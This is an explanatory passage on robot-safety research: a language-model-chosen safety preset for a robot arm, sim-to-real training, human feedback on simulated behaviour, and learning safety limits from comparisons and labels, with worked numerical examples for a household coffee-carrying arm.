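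Eighteen people tested the system with a real arm, and 16 of them had experience with robots. They first saw the shield work with the beginner, intermediate and expert presets, and chose one. The robot then handed them a screwdriver in two ways. The baseline planned only for success, while Text2Interaction followed an instruction the researchers had written about the handle. Finally, each person gave their own instruction.

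Seventeen of the 18 participants (94%) preferred Text2Interaction to the baseline. That isn't very surprising, since the baseline didn't account for which end of the screwdriver it presented. Twelve preferred the handover that followed their own instruction to the one that followed the researchers' instruction. This result is more informative because it suggests that people wanted different things and that the system could distinguish between their preferences. Fifteen agreed that the system took their preferences into account.

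In simulation, the system wrote working preference programs for all 45 trials across 15 tasks. It had the most trouble with vague requests, such as placing an object "as far left of the table as possible". It could also fail on requests unlike its examples. Given the screwdriver task as an example, it could handle "Hand me an ice cream" but not a request to fold paper into a square. Thumm and colleagues warn that language models tend to invent a solution in such cases instead of returning nothing.

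Nine participants chose the intermediate preset and nine chose expert. Nobody chose beginner, not even the two people without robotics experience. Only a third of the participants had a strong preference about the preset, though.

### If the language model picks "expert" for a beginner

The study doesn't test this case. The participants chose their own presets, and the researchers fixed the controller settings before asking the language model for the rest. But the design lets the language model choose, and the presets differ a great deal:

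| | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint speed (radians per second) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Highest joint acceleration (radians per second squared) | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest speed at contact (meters per second) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Contact energy for 4.26 kg (joules) | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.085 |

The values in the last row are only a rough guide. They do not come from the paper, and they use the effective mass of the arm in the SARA shield tests, while Text2Interaction ran on a different arm.

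Even with the wrong preset, the shield would still slow the arm to 0.2 meters per second before it could touch anyone, and the proof doesn't depend on the person having any experience. This is an advantage over letting the language model control the motors directly, because a misunderstanding can only lead to a different preset from a list that engineers have prepared.

The mistake would still matter, because energy grows with the square of speed, and the expert preset allows a contact with 16 times the energy of the beginner preset. By the rough figures in the table, the expert preset's energy is below SARA shield's limit for a blunt surface touching a face, but about four times its limit for an edge that clamps a hand. Only the beginner preset is within the limit for an edge, which is relevant here because the object in this study was a screwdriver.

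Even before any contact, the expert preset also makes a beginner more likely to break the proof's assumptions. A point on the arm 70 cm from a joint turning at full speed moves at 1.4 meters per second with the expert preset and 0.18 with the beginner one, and the expert preset lets the arm brake ten times as hard. Someone who has never worked with a robot may throw up a hand when an arm comes toward them that fast and stops abruptly. The hand might move faster than 1.6 meters per second or straight into the arm, and the proof assumes it does neither.

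The presets control both joint speed in open space, which is largely a matter of taste, and the highest speed at contact, which is part of the safety limit. If a request for faster service can raise the contact speed, the user's preferences can change the shield. The participants' choices suggest that people would make such requests to get a faster robot, much as the user of the walking robot came to prefer smaller margins.

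A manufacturer could separate the two by fixing the contact speed at a value safe for the least experienced person who might be nearby and letting the language model choose only the other settings. A wrong choice would then make the arm less comfortable for a beginner but would not change how hard it could hit them. Alternatively, the manufacturer could let the language model select a slower preset on its own but require confirmation for a faster one. The confirmation should come from whoever is within the arm's reach, since an experienced owner may give the instruction while a guest sits beside the arm.

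Language can also be useful for adding limits. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey of learning methods for tasks that involve sustained contact, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) suggest translating an instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N on cable" into a formal constraint that the safety layer enforces. They also warn that current models still make mistakes when they translate words into forces, regions and tolerances, partly because there are too few recorded failures and near misses to learn from. If the shield adds such a constraint to the engineers' limits, a bad translation may make the arm too cautious or leave out the protection the user asked for, but the arm must still stay within the engineers' limits.

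## Training in simulation before moving in the home

A shield limits how badly a trial can hurt someone, but the robot still has to carry out the trial, and few owners would sit through more than a few dozen. Trials run much faster in simulation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports running 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. At 50 steps per second, a physical robot would need about 46 days of continuous movement for the same number of steps.

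Developers can train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to the robot, which may continue learning. They can also show a user simulated behavior and ask for her opinion, so that she can reject a dangerous movement before any robot makes it. Both methods depend on how well the simulation matches the home.

### Why a simulated kitchen differs from a real one

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot's behavior in simulation and its behavior in the physical world. For the arm carrying coffee, part of this gap comes from the contact between the gripper and the mug's handle. Friction there changes when the handle is wet, and a small error in the simulated friction can determine whether the simulated mug falls.

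Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A rigid mug has one position and one orientation, but a sleeve or washcloth can fold in countless ways, so simulators have to use simplified models of cloth. Sensing also introduces errors, because simulated cameras often deliver clean images instantly, while real images are affected by steam, glare and delays.

People's reactions are the hardest part to simulate. Engineers can measure friction, but they have no formula for how a guest will react when a robot's arm moves toward her, and her reaction depends partly on how the arm has behaved so far. Reactions also change quickly. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), after about 30 minutes, people with little experience of physical robots paused less and moved more at the same time as the robot. A simulated guest that initially behaves like a real one may therefore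 be inaccurate a few hours later.

A simulation that models people inaccurately can also teach the robot bad habits. If simulated people always step aside, the arm may learn to keep moving when someone is in its way. The simulated person in Thumm and Althoff's experiments was a recording that could not react, so the arm could not learn how its movements affect people.

### Varying the simulator, and penalizing disagreement

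Domain randomization is the usual way to deal with the gap between simulation and reality. Developers vary the simulator's settings from run to run instead of looking for one correct set, for example by drawing the friction, the weight of the mug and the motor delay from chosen ranges. A policy that works across all these versions is more likely to work in the real kitchen.

A policy trained on many simulated versions of a home can still be unsafe in a real one, because training usually limits the average cost over all the versions. Suppose the cost budget is 25, and a policy has a cost of 0 in the half of the simulated kitchens where the handle is dry and 40 in the half where it is wet. The average is 20, which meets the budget, but in a real kitchen with a wet handle the cost is 40. Conditions in the real kitchen may also fall outside the ranges the developers chose to simulate.

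SPiDR makes training more cautious where the simulators disagree. At each simulated step, several versions of the simulator predict what will happen next, and the algorithm adds a penalty to the cost:

penalized cost = cost + λ × variance of the predictions

Suppose four versions predict how far the mug will be from the seated person after the next movement. For a slow movement they predict 40, 41, 40 and 41 cm, a variance of 0.25. For a fast one they predict 40, 34, 46 and 36 cm, a variance of 21. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.025 for the slow movement and 2.1 for the fast one. The policy therefore learns to avoid fast movements there, even if none of the simulated runs went wrong.

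As and colleagues prove that the average cost on the real robot is at most the average cost in simulation plus a term that grows with the mismatch between the two. If the penalty is at least as large as that term, a policy that stays within the budget in simulation also stays within it on the real robot, from the first run.

The researchers tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1, with ten. SPiDR stayed within the safety budget on both robots, and the Go1 never fell. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots. It also drove the car less well, because it often overshot the target. RAMU, an earlier method designed to cope with simulator errors, followed commands in only 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, though the researchers used its default settings.

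The guarantee depends on choosing a large enough λ, and calculating the exact value would require data from the real robot. More importantly for a home, disagreement between simulators reveals only the errors they do not share. If the guest sits still in every simulator, their predictions of where she will be are the same, and the penalty for passing close to her is zero. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average cost.

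### A cautious policy that takes over

SPiDR finishes learning before the robot moves. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets the robot continue learning afterwards. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, called a prior, trained in simulation or on recorded data. The prior may be slow but must stay within the cost budget, and SPiDR is one way to train it.

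On the robot, a second policy tries to do better. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + forecast cost < budget

The forecast assumes the robot takes the proposed action now and follows the cautious policy afterward. It includes a penalty for uncertainty in the model SOOPER is learning of the robot and its surroundings. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

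Suppose the budget is 25 and the kitchen arm has already incurred a cost of 12 when the new policy proposes a shortcut behind the guest's chair. The forecast further cost is 15, including a penalty of 9 for uncertainty. The total of 27 exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes the mug the long way round. If later runs reduce the penalty to 3, the total falls to 21 and the arm may try the shortcut.

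Between real runs, the new policy practices in the learned model. A practice run ends wherever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there, so it learns to avoid takeovers where it can safely do better by itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. Data from these visits make the predictions more accurate and gradually expand the range of behavior allowed. SafeOpt expands its safe set in a similar way, but for a few settings instead of a whole policy.

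Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every policy the robot runs during learning stays within the budget on average. They also prove that the robot's average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks toward zero as it learns. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe in every version of the world that is plausible under the initial model, and that the model's error bands always contain the true values. In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, so those bands could be too narrow.

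SOOPER was the only one of four algorithms to stay within the budget throughout learning in all five simulated tasks, whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. On hardware, it drove a race car to a goal behind three tires, with delays in the motors and the motion tracking. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the budget as it learned and ended up earning about twice the reward of its cautious policy.

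This is good evidence that a robot can improve on its simulated training without first becoming less safe. But the track had no people on it, and the researchers could start a new run whenever one ended. In a kitchen, someone would have to wipe up any spilled coffee and put the mug back. Wendl and colleagues list learning without such resets as an open problem. Their method also does not yet support limits on particular states, such as "never within 30 cm of a person."

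### Asking about behavior that never happened

The simulator can also supply the runs that a user judges. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, an algorithm that generates hypothetical behavior from a model of the surroundings. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and ReQueST trains a reward model on these labels. The robot then plans its real actions with both models.

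ReQueST looks for four kinds of behavior: runs whose scores from the reward model are uncertain, runs with high scores, runs with low scores, and runs unlike any it has already shown the user. The high-scoring runs are especially useful for safety. If the reward model gives a good score to an arm that knocks a lid into the wrong bowl, as the models tested by Tian and colleagues did, the user can correct the model before the real arm does this.

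In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training, so methods that used feedback only about real movements rarely covered the trap. Their agents crashed in 75% of later tests that started near it. ReQueST let the user give feedback about the trap without the agent going there, and its agent never crashed. The researchers designed the task to bring out this difference. They also wrote the model of movement by hand instead of learning it from data, and used a computer program as the user.

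Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced both shortcuts with people. Paid contractors explored a simulated 3D arena with apples to collect and a cliff edge to avoid, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. A contractor then watched clips generated by the network and drew a curve for each one to rate how good or bad every moment was. The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard learner collected all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times.

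Neither study used preference comparisons. Liu and colleagues brought them to imagined behavior in 2023, and Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, made the process faster and added reasons. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. A neural network learns a world model, which is a simulator built from recordings, in this case of a car racing game.
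2. A person drives inside the world model for about five minutes and deliberately makes mistakes, such as leaving the road.
3. The person watches pairs of short clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe. If both are, she also says which one she prefers.
4. The car plans by imagining many sequences of actions and carrying out the start of the one with the highest predicted score.

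In the second step, ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate a single clip while the user waited. Having a person drive also produced more varied clips.

The reasons change what the reward model learns. If one clip is unsafe and the other is not, the target for the safe clip's Bradley–Terry probability is 1. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is 0.75. With c = 1, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a utility difference of about 1.1, while a probability of 1 would need an infinite difference. Training therefore keeps increasing the utility difference between safe and unsafe clips, but stops increasing it between two safe clips once it reaches about 1.1.

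This table compares what the three methods needed and how many unsafe events they caused:

| Study | Recordings for the model | Feedback | Unsafe events in training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, trap task | none | labels from a simulated user | 0 | other methods also rarely entered the trap in training |
| Rahtz and colleagues, cliff task | 15,000 runs, 160 person-hours | 700 curves, 10 person-hours | only the contractors' own falls | 3 to 20 times as many for a standard learner |
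| Kazantzidis and colleagues, racing game | 600 runs | 500 comparisons, about 66 minutes | 0 | about 50,000 steps on the grass for a standard learner |

The zero in the last row excludes unsafe events in the recordings, which Kazantzidis and colleagues treated as already available. Rahtz and colleagues, by contrast, counted their contractors' mistakes as unsafe events. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately included unsafe driving in some recordings because a world model trained without examples of failure may not predict failures well. Rahtz and colleagues found that removing the unsafe recordings made no significant difference to safety in their arena, where an agent can approach the edge without falling.

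They doubt that this would work for a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because the cup goes from safe to broken almost instantly. Both groups suggest recording low-stakes versions of such accidents, such as dropping plastic cups. That could work for the kitchen arm, but nobody can record a low-stakes version of frightening a guest. The amount of data is also a concern. Rahtz and colleagues write that they cannot tell how their 160 hours would translate to a real task like loading a dishwasher.

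DROPJ kept the car almost entirely off the grass, though the car drove more slowly than with plain comparisons. When a second person answered all the questions, the car stayed off the grass completely and scored about 2,090 points. The standard learner, which had access to the game's own scoring, reached about 2,800. Among the pairs that both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. They both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some because the world model had produced nonsensical images.

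The method is sensitive to mistakes about safety. Random errors in 60% of the answers about harmless pairs had little effect, but the car's driving became much worse once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried a harder game with potholes and other cars, which took 1,500 comparisons. When they gave more weight to one danger, the car usually ran into another more often. The reasons therefore act as priorities within a reward, and a hard limit would still need a separate mechanism.

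### Would she feel the same in the room?

These methods assume that a person who watches a clip judges the movement as they would if it happened beside them. De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested part of this assumption in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*. They showed 31 people pairs of simulated runs in which a wheeled robot drives past a person. The participants saw the same pairs through a virtual reality headset and as flat video from two angles. They were more confident in their answers with the headset, and said it gave them a clearer sense of space than video from the simulated person's viewpoint. The consistency of their preferences also differed significantly between the interfaces, as did the behavior of policies trained on those preferences.

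An owner who trains her robot by judging video clips may therefore get different behavior than if she had judged the same runs in a VR headset. But the headset also showed a simulation, and the robot couldn't hit the person wearing it, so the difference between judging video and judging a real robot could be larger or smaller than the difference between video and headset.

Two studies with physical robots offer weaker evidence. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) had ten people watch a small arm move a board game piece, both in person and on video. Changes in timing affected how lifelike and intelligent the arm seemed in person, but these effects were not statistically significant on video. Some judgments were similar in both settings. For example, people tended to find a fast placement of the piece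 rushed. The researchers did not ask about comfort or danger.

In *Safe Spot* (2024), people who had already encountered a four-legged robot in person rated its safety slightly lower than people who knew it only from media such as online videos (3.3 versus 3.5), though the two groups may have differed in other ways. One participant felt less comfortable close to the robot after it seemed to stumble, an event that a developer might cut from a video.

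A clip is a poor substitute for real touch. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe *PrioriTouch*, a system for robot arms that help with tasks such as bathing someone in bed. They point out that what people say they would accept can differ from what is comfortable under real contact. Comfort depends on pressure, speed, duration, posture, clothing and tiredness.

Owners can also misjudge danger from a clip, because it shows only what the model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that a wet mug will stay in the gripper, the owner sees a clean delivery and approves it, which makes the robot more likely to spill the coffee. Clips are most useful for mistakes that anyone can see and that the model predicts correctly, such as carrying the mug over a laptop. They are less suitable for deciding how close to a person the arm may pass, and they cannot show how hard it may press.

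### What is left for the physical robot

Some of what the robot still has to learn after simulation concerns only the machine and the house, such as how firmly its arm can grip the family's mugs, how quickly it can stop while holding a full one, and how inaccurate its camera is when the sun comes through the window. It can learn most of this using cold water in a plastic mug, with nobody in reach.

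A robot needs a person present to learn what is comfortable, but it can experiment in simulation rather than on them. When a user of PrioriTouch says, for example, that their stomach hurts a bit, the robot arm lowers its force limit for that part of the body and withdraws to a safe position. It then copies the situation into a digital twin, a simulation of that arm and person. There it tries different priorities among the parts of the body it touches, because easing the pressure on the stomach may increase it on the shoulder. Once it finds an order that works, it resumes the task.

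The person still has to feel some discomfort before the robot learns about it, but only once or twice instead of during every trial. The twin also has to predict the forces correctly. The kitchen arm could do the same with distance and speed, starting with slower settings than the owner's answers to clips would suggest and correcting them with a few comparisons of real runs.

Recordings of a family made before the robot arrives can't show how they will react to it, so no one can prepare simulated reactions from them in advance. Recordings from the first weeks may not be enough either. Participants in *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* got used to a fairly slow robot that never failed or suddenly changed how it moved. A robot that keeps learning does change, and people may have to get used to it again. The robot's protection against hitting people should therefore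 not rely on a simulated person's habits. The shield that Thumm and colleagues built for avoiding contact doesn't rely on such habits, because it allows for every place the person could reach before the arm stops.

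## Learning the safety limit itself from people

A shield can enforce a limit only after someone has defined it, and many household harms have no defined limit. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot about to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can drag the pitcher off the table without coming near it. An engineer who thought of this case could write a rule for it, but a house contains more such cases than anyone can list.

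Some researchers try to learn the safety limit from people's feedback instead of having an engineer specify it. People compare or label the robot's runs, and an algorithm infers which behavior they would rule out.

### Why a limit and not just another preference

Sometimes only the people in the house know what would harm them. A robot arm that approaches from the left may startle a man who sees poorly on that side, and the manufacturer doesn't know he lives there. Other harms depend on context. Tsai and colleagues point out that, near electronics, a robot must move a cup of water differently from an empty one. They also discuss 30 trials in which a four-legged robot used CORE, a navigation method that infers safety rules from camera images. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

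A designer could include such judgments in the robot's reward as a penalty or impose them as constraints. The ETH Zurich doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that constraints are a particularly natural way to represent human preferences when safety is at stake. One reason is that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Suppose the kitchen arm earns 1 point for every second it saves and loses 5 points for passing within 30 cm of the seated person. If the close pass saves 3 seconds, the arm goes the long way round. If someone leaves a stool in the way and the close pass now saves 10 seconds, the arm takes it, even though people's views of what is safe haven't changed. A constraint would rule out the close pass in both cases.

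Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, tested two ways to represent a simulated car's driving rules, as a penalty or as a constraint. The car had to hold a certain speed while respecting rules such as not getting too close to other cars. When the task changed to pulling over, the old penalty was so strong that the car didn't pull over. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with the penalty tried to squeeze between them to keep its speed, while the one with the constraint stopped. The penalty needed a different weight in each situation, but the constraint needed no adjustment.

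Learned limits can also transfer to new surroundings. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations how to carry a tray safely, then carried it safely around a T-shaped object that wasn't in the demonstrations.

Learning a limit takes many answers. In the driving task, the best algorithm with a guarantee needed about 100,000 yes-or-no judgments of whether a way of driving was acceptable. Using narrower error bands reduced this to about 1,000 but removed the guarantee. At 8 seconds per answer, roughly the pace of the people who judged clips of the racing game, 1,000 answers take about two hours and 100,000 take more than nine days without a break. The algorithm also tries unacceptable controllers while it learns, which Lindner and colleagues allow because the trials are simulated.

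### Inferring a cost from comparisons and labels

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, combine comparisons with labels. Someone sees two runs, picks the safer one, and labels each run safe or unsafe. A neural network then learns a cost C for every run, with zero as the limit. For comparisons it uses the Bradley–Terry formula with c = 1, except that the run with the lower cost is now the likelier choice. It treats a label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, which supplies the missing absolute level:

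P(run labeled safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C))

The robot then learns a policy whose average cost is at most zero.

The Bradley–Terry model is good at ranking runs but poor at estimating how bad the worst ones are. If a run's cost is 5 higher than that of a clean delivery, the model predicts that people will judge the clean delivery safer 99.3% of the time. If the difference is 50, it predicts they will do so practically every time. A few hundred answers would look much the same in both cases, so training on them would do little to give the worse run a much higher cost.

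This matters because costs in such tasks are usually heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs are far worse than the rest. Li, Ruan and Geng attribute this to chains of events, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another. An expected-cost constraint depends on the average, and a few very bad runs can determine it. Here is an invented example with ten runs:

| Runs | True cost | Learned cost | Learned cost with a dead zone |
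|---|---|---|---|
| 7 clean runs | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 runs with a bump | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 run with many collisions | 120 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 25 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Limit | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The learned costs in the third column rank every run correctly and put each one on the right side of the limit. But their average is below the limit, so the policy looks safe even though its true average cost is well over the limit.

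The last column shows the dead zone, a remedy that Li, Ruan and Geng propose. During training, an unsafe run has to score above δ, which they initially set to 1, instead of just above 0. For an unsafe run whose current estimate is 0, this strengthens the upward correction in each training step from 0.50 to 0.73.

They prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost than ordinary training does, which they describe as a heavier tail. But δ is the same for a bump as for a pile-up. In the example, the true cost is 100 over the limit for the worst run and 10 over for a bump, while the learned costs are 4 and 2. The dead zone can therefore correct the average without showing how much worse the worst run was.

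The method also adds a variance term to the training objective:

−ζ × (variance of the learned costs) / (entropy of the answers)

Training minimizes this, so it favors costs that differ clearly between runs. Entropy measures how mixed the answers are, and ζ sets the strength of the term. A policy improves by comparing the costs of its own runs, so it learns little if they are all nearly equal. On a simulated navigation task with a limit of 20, the average cost halfway through training was 18.4 with this term and 24.8 without it. By the end, the average cost was 18.5 with the term and 18.4 without it, but the policy trained with the term had a better task score. The term therefore sped up learning without making the final policy safer. With ζ ten times as large, the score collapsed and the cost exceeded the limit.

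In the first stage of training, the cost model learned from 18,000 queries about recorded runs. In the second, 2,000 more queries followed while the policy was learning, and the algorithm adjusted δ until the share of runs the model predicted to be unsafe matched the share labeled unsafe. The final policy's cost was 18.5 with the second stage and 22.7 without it, against a limit of 20. A limit learned only from old recordings was therefore slightly too loose for a policy that behaved in new ways.

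### What the simulated robots did

Li, Ruan and Geng compared their method with three others on six simulated tasks. One was an oracle that knew the true cost. Another used the plain Bradley–Terry model with labels, and the third was RLSF, an earlier method that classifies behavior as safe or unsafe. These are the average true costs on the three navigation tasks, with task scores in brackets:

| Task and limit | True cost known | With dead zone | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
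|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push a box, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Press a button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

The dead-zone method met the limit in all six tasks, while plain Bradley–Terry exceeded it in five. RLSF's policy was so cautious that it barely did the navigation tasks. In the button task, the plain model's predictions were 82% accurate, against 80% for the dead-zone method, yet its policy exceeded the limit by a quarter. A developer who checks only how often a cost model agrees with people could easily miss such a violation.

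All the robot and driving results come from simulation, and a program that knew the true cost gave all the feedback. Li, Ruan and Geng acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. The recorded runs also came from an agent trained with the true cost, which nobody would have if the limit were really unknown. A cost of 18.5 in the first task means about 18 collisions in a run of 1,000 steps. This is a useful test of whether an algorithm can recover an average, but a household limit on scalds would have to be far lower.

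### Learning a policy without a cost model

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, leave out the cost model because its errors can accumulate over a long task. Their method, PreSA, learns a policy directly from recorded clips. People say which of two clips does the task better and, separately, whether each clip is safe.

PreSA first trains a reference policy to imitate the recordings. It then scores each clip by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference to choose the actions in it. Training raises the scores of preferred clips relative to the others. A constraint requires safe clips to score above the average and unsafe clips to score below it. The probability of labeling a clip correctly must average at least 0.90 or 0.95. Because this is an average over clips, the policy can meet the constraint even if it scores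 a few very dangerous clips as safe.

With computer-generated answers, PreSA stayed within the cost limit in 31 of 38 simulated tasks. An adapted version of Safe RLHF, which learns separate reward and cost models, did so in 12. PreSA did less well on one family of 21 tasks, where its average cost was 1.23 times the limit. On the ten of these that the paper presents as representative, the average was only 0.78 times the limit.

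Gong and colleagues also used human answers for two driving-simulator tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People who didn't know which method had produced each drive judged 85% of PreSA's drives safe, compared with 63% for Safe RLHF. A third policy, trained on a single preference that mixed performance with safety, reached 77%. Asking about safety separately therefore seems to help, though the test was small and people still judged about one in seven of PreSA's drives unsafe.

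PreSA also needs a fair amount of reliable feedback. On one family of eight tasks, its average cost was twice the limit with 100 pairs of clips, 1.09 times the limit with 500, and 0.84 times the limit with 2,000. When the researchers reversed 30% of the safety labels in a task where a ball has to move forward, the cost rose from 0.09 to 1.49 times the limit.

### Safety that a crowd has in common

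Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from ordinary comparisons by many users who want different things but all avoid the same dangers. They never ask these users about safety. They model each user's reward as the sum of a personal part and a shared part that subtracts a large penalty K for every unsafe action.

If K is large enough, no personal taste can outweigh it. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the personal part is worth between −1 and 1 at each step. The personal part can then differ by at most 200 between two runs, so if K is above 200, every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited answers of this kind will also rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

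Adding that model to the reward for a new task works poorly, however, because the model also learns the majority's personal goals. If most users wanted a slow robot, it penalizes speed even when speed is harmless. Lin and Brown have the robot learn skills instead. One neural network groups users by their answers, and another learns a policy for each kind of user. For a new task, a higher-level policy chooses among these skills and is trained only to do the task well. Since every skill comes from people who avoid the shared dangers, combinations of skills should avoid them too. The proof assumes that each skill is optimal, and it allows more violations as the skills get worse.

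In six simulated environments, two versions of the crowd method reduced safety costs to 2% and 3% of those of a robot that ignored safety. Their average task scores were 92% and 93% of those of an oracle that knew the safety rule. A simple sum of rewards scored 82%, and did worse when one group supplied ten times as many answers as the others. But when the simulated users answered about safety alone, a simple method scored 104% with a safety cost of 1%. So separate safety answers are better where people can give them, and the crowd method is mainly useful for comparisons that someone has already collected.

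The crowd in these experiments was also simulated, and every user put safety first, which a real owner in a hurry may not do. When Lin and Brown reversed some answers at random, safety got worse while task performance barely changed. An owner would have trouble noticing the drop in safety because the robot would still do its job well.

### One harm in 10,000 runs

Suppose the kitchen arm scalds someone in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The owner answers 200 comparisons, which show her 400 clips of typical runs. The chance that at least one clip shows a scald is

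1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^400 ≈ 3.9%

About 96% of owners would therefore finish without seeing the harm that is most important for the limit to prevent. The dead zone doesn't solve this, because it raises the cost only of unsafe runs that are in the data. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, an owner would need about 30,000 clips, or 15,000 comparisons, which would take 33 hours at 8 seconds per comparison.

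Labeling mistakes make the problem harder. If people mislabel 1% of 30,000 clips, the set will contain about 300 safe runs labeled unsafe and only three scalds. An algorithm that learns from real people has to tolerate a few inconsistent answers, so it could easily treat the three scalds as noise.

At three drinks a day, a scald in 1 of 10,000 runs happens about once every nine years in one home, so a single family is unlikely to see one during training. If the manufacturer has robots in 100,000 homes, about 30 scalds happen every day.

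None of the experiments above test this situation. In four of PreSA's tasks, between 35% and 83% of the clips were unsafe, depending on the task and the cost limit. Lin and Brown's data included runs from agents they had trained to ignore safety. These methods can learn a boundary when they have many examples from both sides of it, but the results are little evidence of how they would handle a danger that appears once or never.

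### Getting examples without waiting for an accident

Engineers can stage accidents instead of waiting for them to happen. Tsai and colleagues propose pairs of scenes that differ only in the path of the cord, with the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher unchanged. For a robot that might wipe a chair with a dirty cloth, they suggest washable paint and replaceable white fabric. Algorithms can help choose what to stage. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses a Gaussian process to estimate an unknown constraint and choose where the next demonstration should start and end. In simulation and on hardware, this recovered the constraint more accurately than choosing at random.

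Staging works only for harms that someone has thought of, so nobody will stage the cord and the pitcher until the idea occurs to them. It still covers many harms, because people can often recognize a bad run without being able to write a rule for it. Staged clips also contain far more accidents than ordinary runs do, so a developer shouldn't use them in a step that estimates how often the robot is unsafe, such as the second stage of Li, Ruan and Geng's training.

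Imagined behavior has a similar weakness, since a simulator can show a scald only if its model predicts one.

Pooling feedback from many homes would provide enough examples of these scalds to learn from, because a fleet of 100,000 arms completes about 110 million runs a year and thousands of those would include one. But a limit learned this way would protect people only after others had been hurt. The pool may also contain no household like that of the man with poor sight on his left side, and averaging over everyone else could hide his needs.

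A cautious estimate of the safety limit forbids anything that nobody has shown to be safe. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with CoCoRL, a method that uses only safe demonstrations. CoCoRL describes each demonstrated policy by its average totals for certain known features, and allows only policies whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated policies' totals.

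Suppose one person demonstrates deliveries that spend 4 seconds near the seated guest and none over the laptop, and another demonstrates deliveries that spend none near the guest and 2 over the laptop. CoCoRL would allow 2 seconds near the guest and 1 over the laptop, halfway between the two. It would reject 4 seconds near the guest combined with 2 over the laptop. It would also reject a route that avoids both, because the demonstrations contain no evidence that less is better. If each safety limit applies to a weighted sum of the features, every allowed policy stays within the unknown limits. Lindner, Chen and colleagues also prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

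They tested CoCoRL in grid worlds and a driving simulator, where the limits carried over to new tasks. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) presents a method that also needs no unsafe examples, and applies it to collision avoidance for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

This kind of caution depends on the choice of features. If the drink's temperature isn't among them, the robot will treat a route demonstrated with iced tea as safe for hot coffee. The demonstrations must also be safe, but a way of carrying coffee that scalds someone once in 10,000 runs will look safe in nearly every recording. CoCoRL's proof covers estimation errors, but the number of recordings it requires grows with the square of the desired precision, so reducing the possible excess over the limit by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many.

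### Adding a learned limit to a written one

A learned limit, like one translated from a user's instructions, is safest when added to the engineers' written limit, because then a mistake in the learned limit can't loosen the written one.

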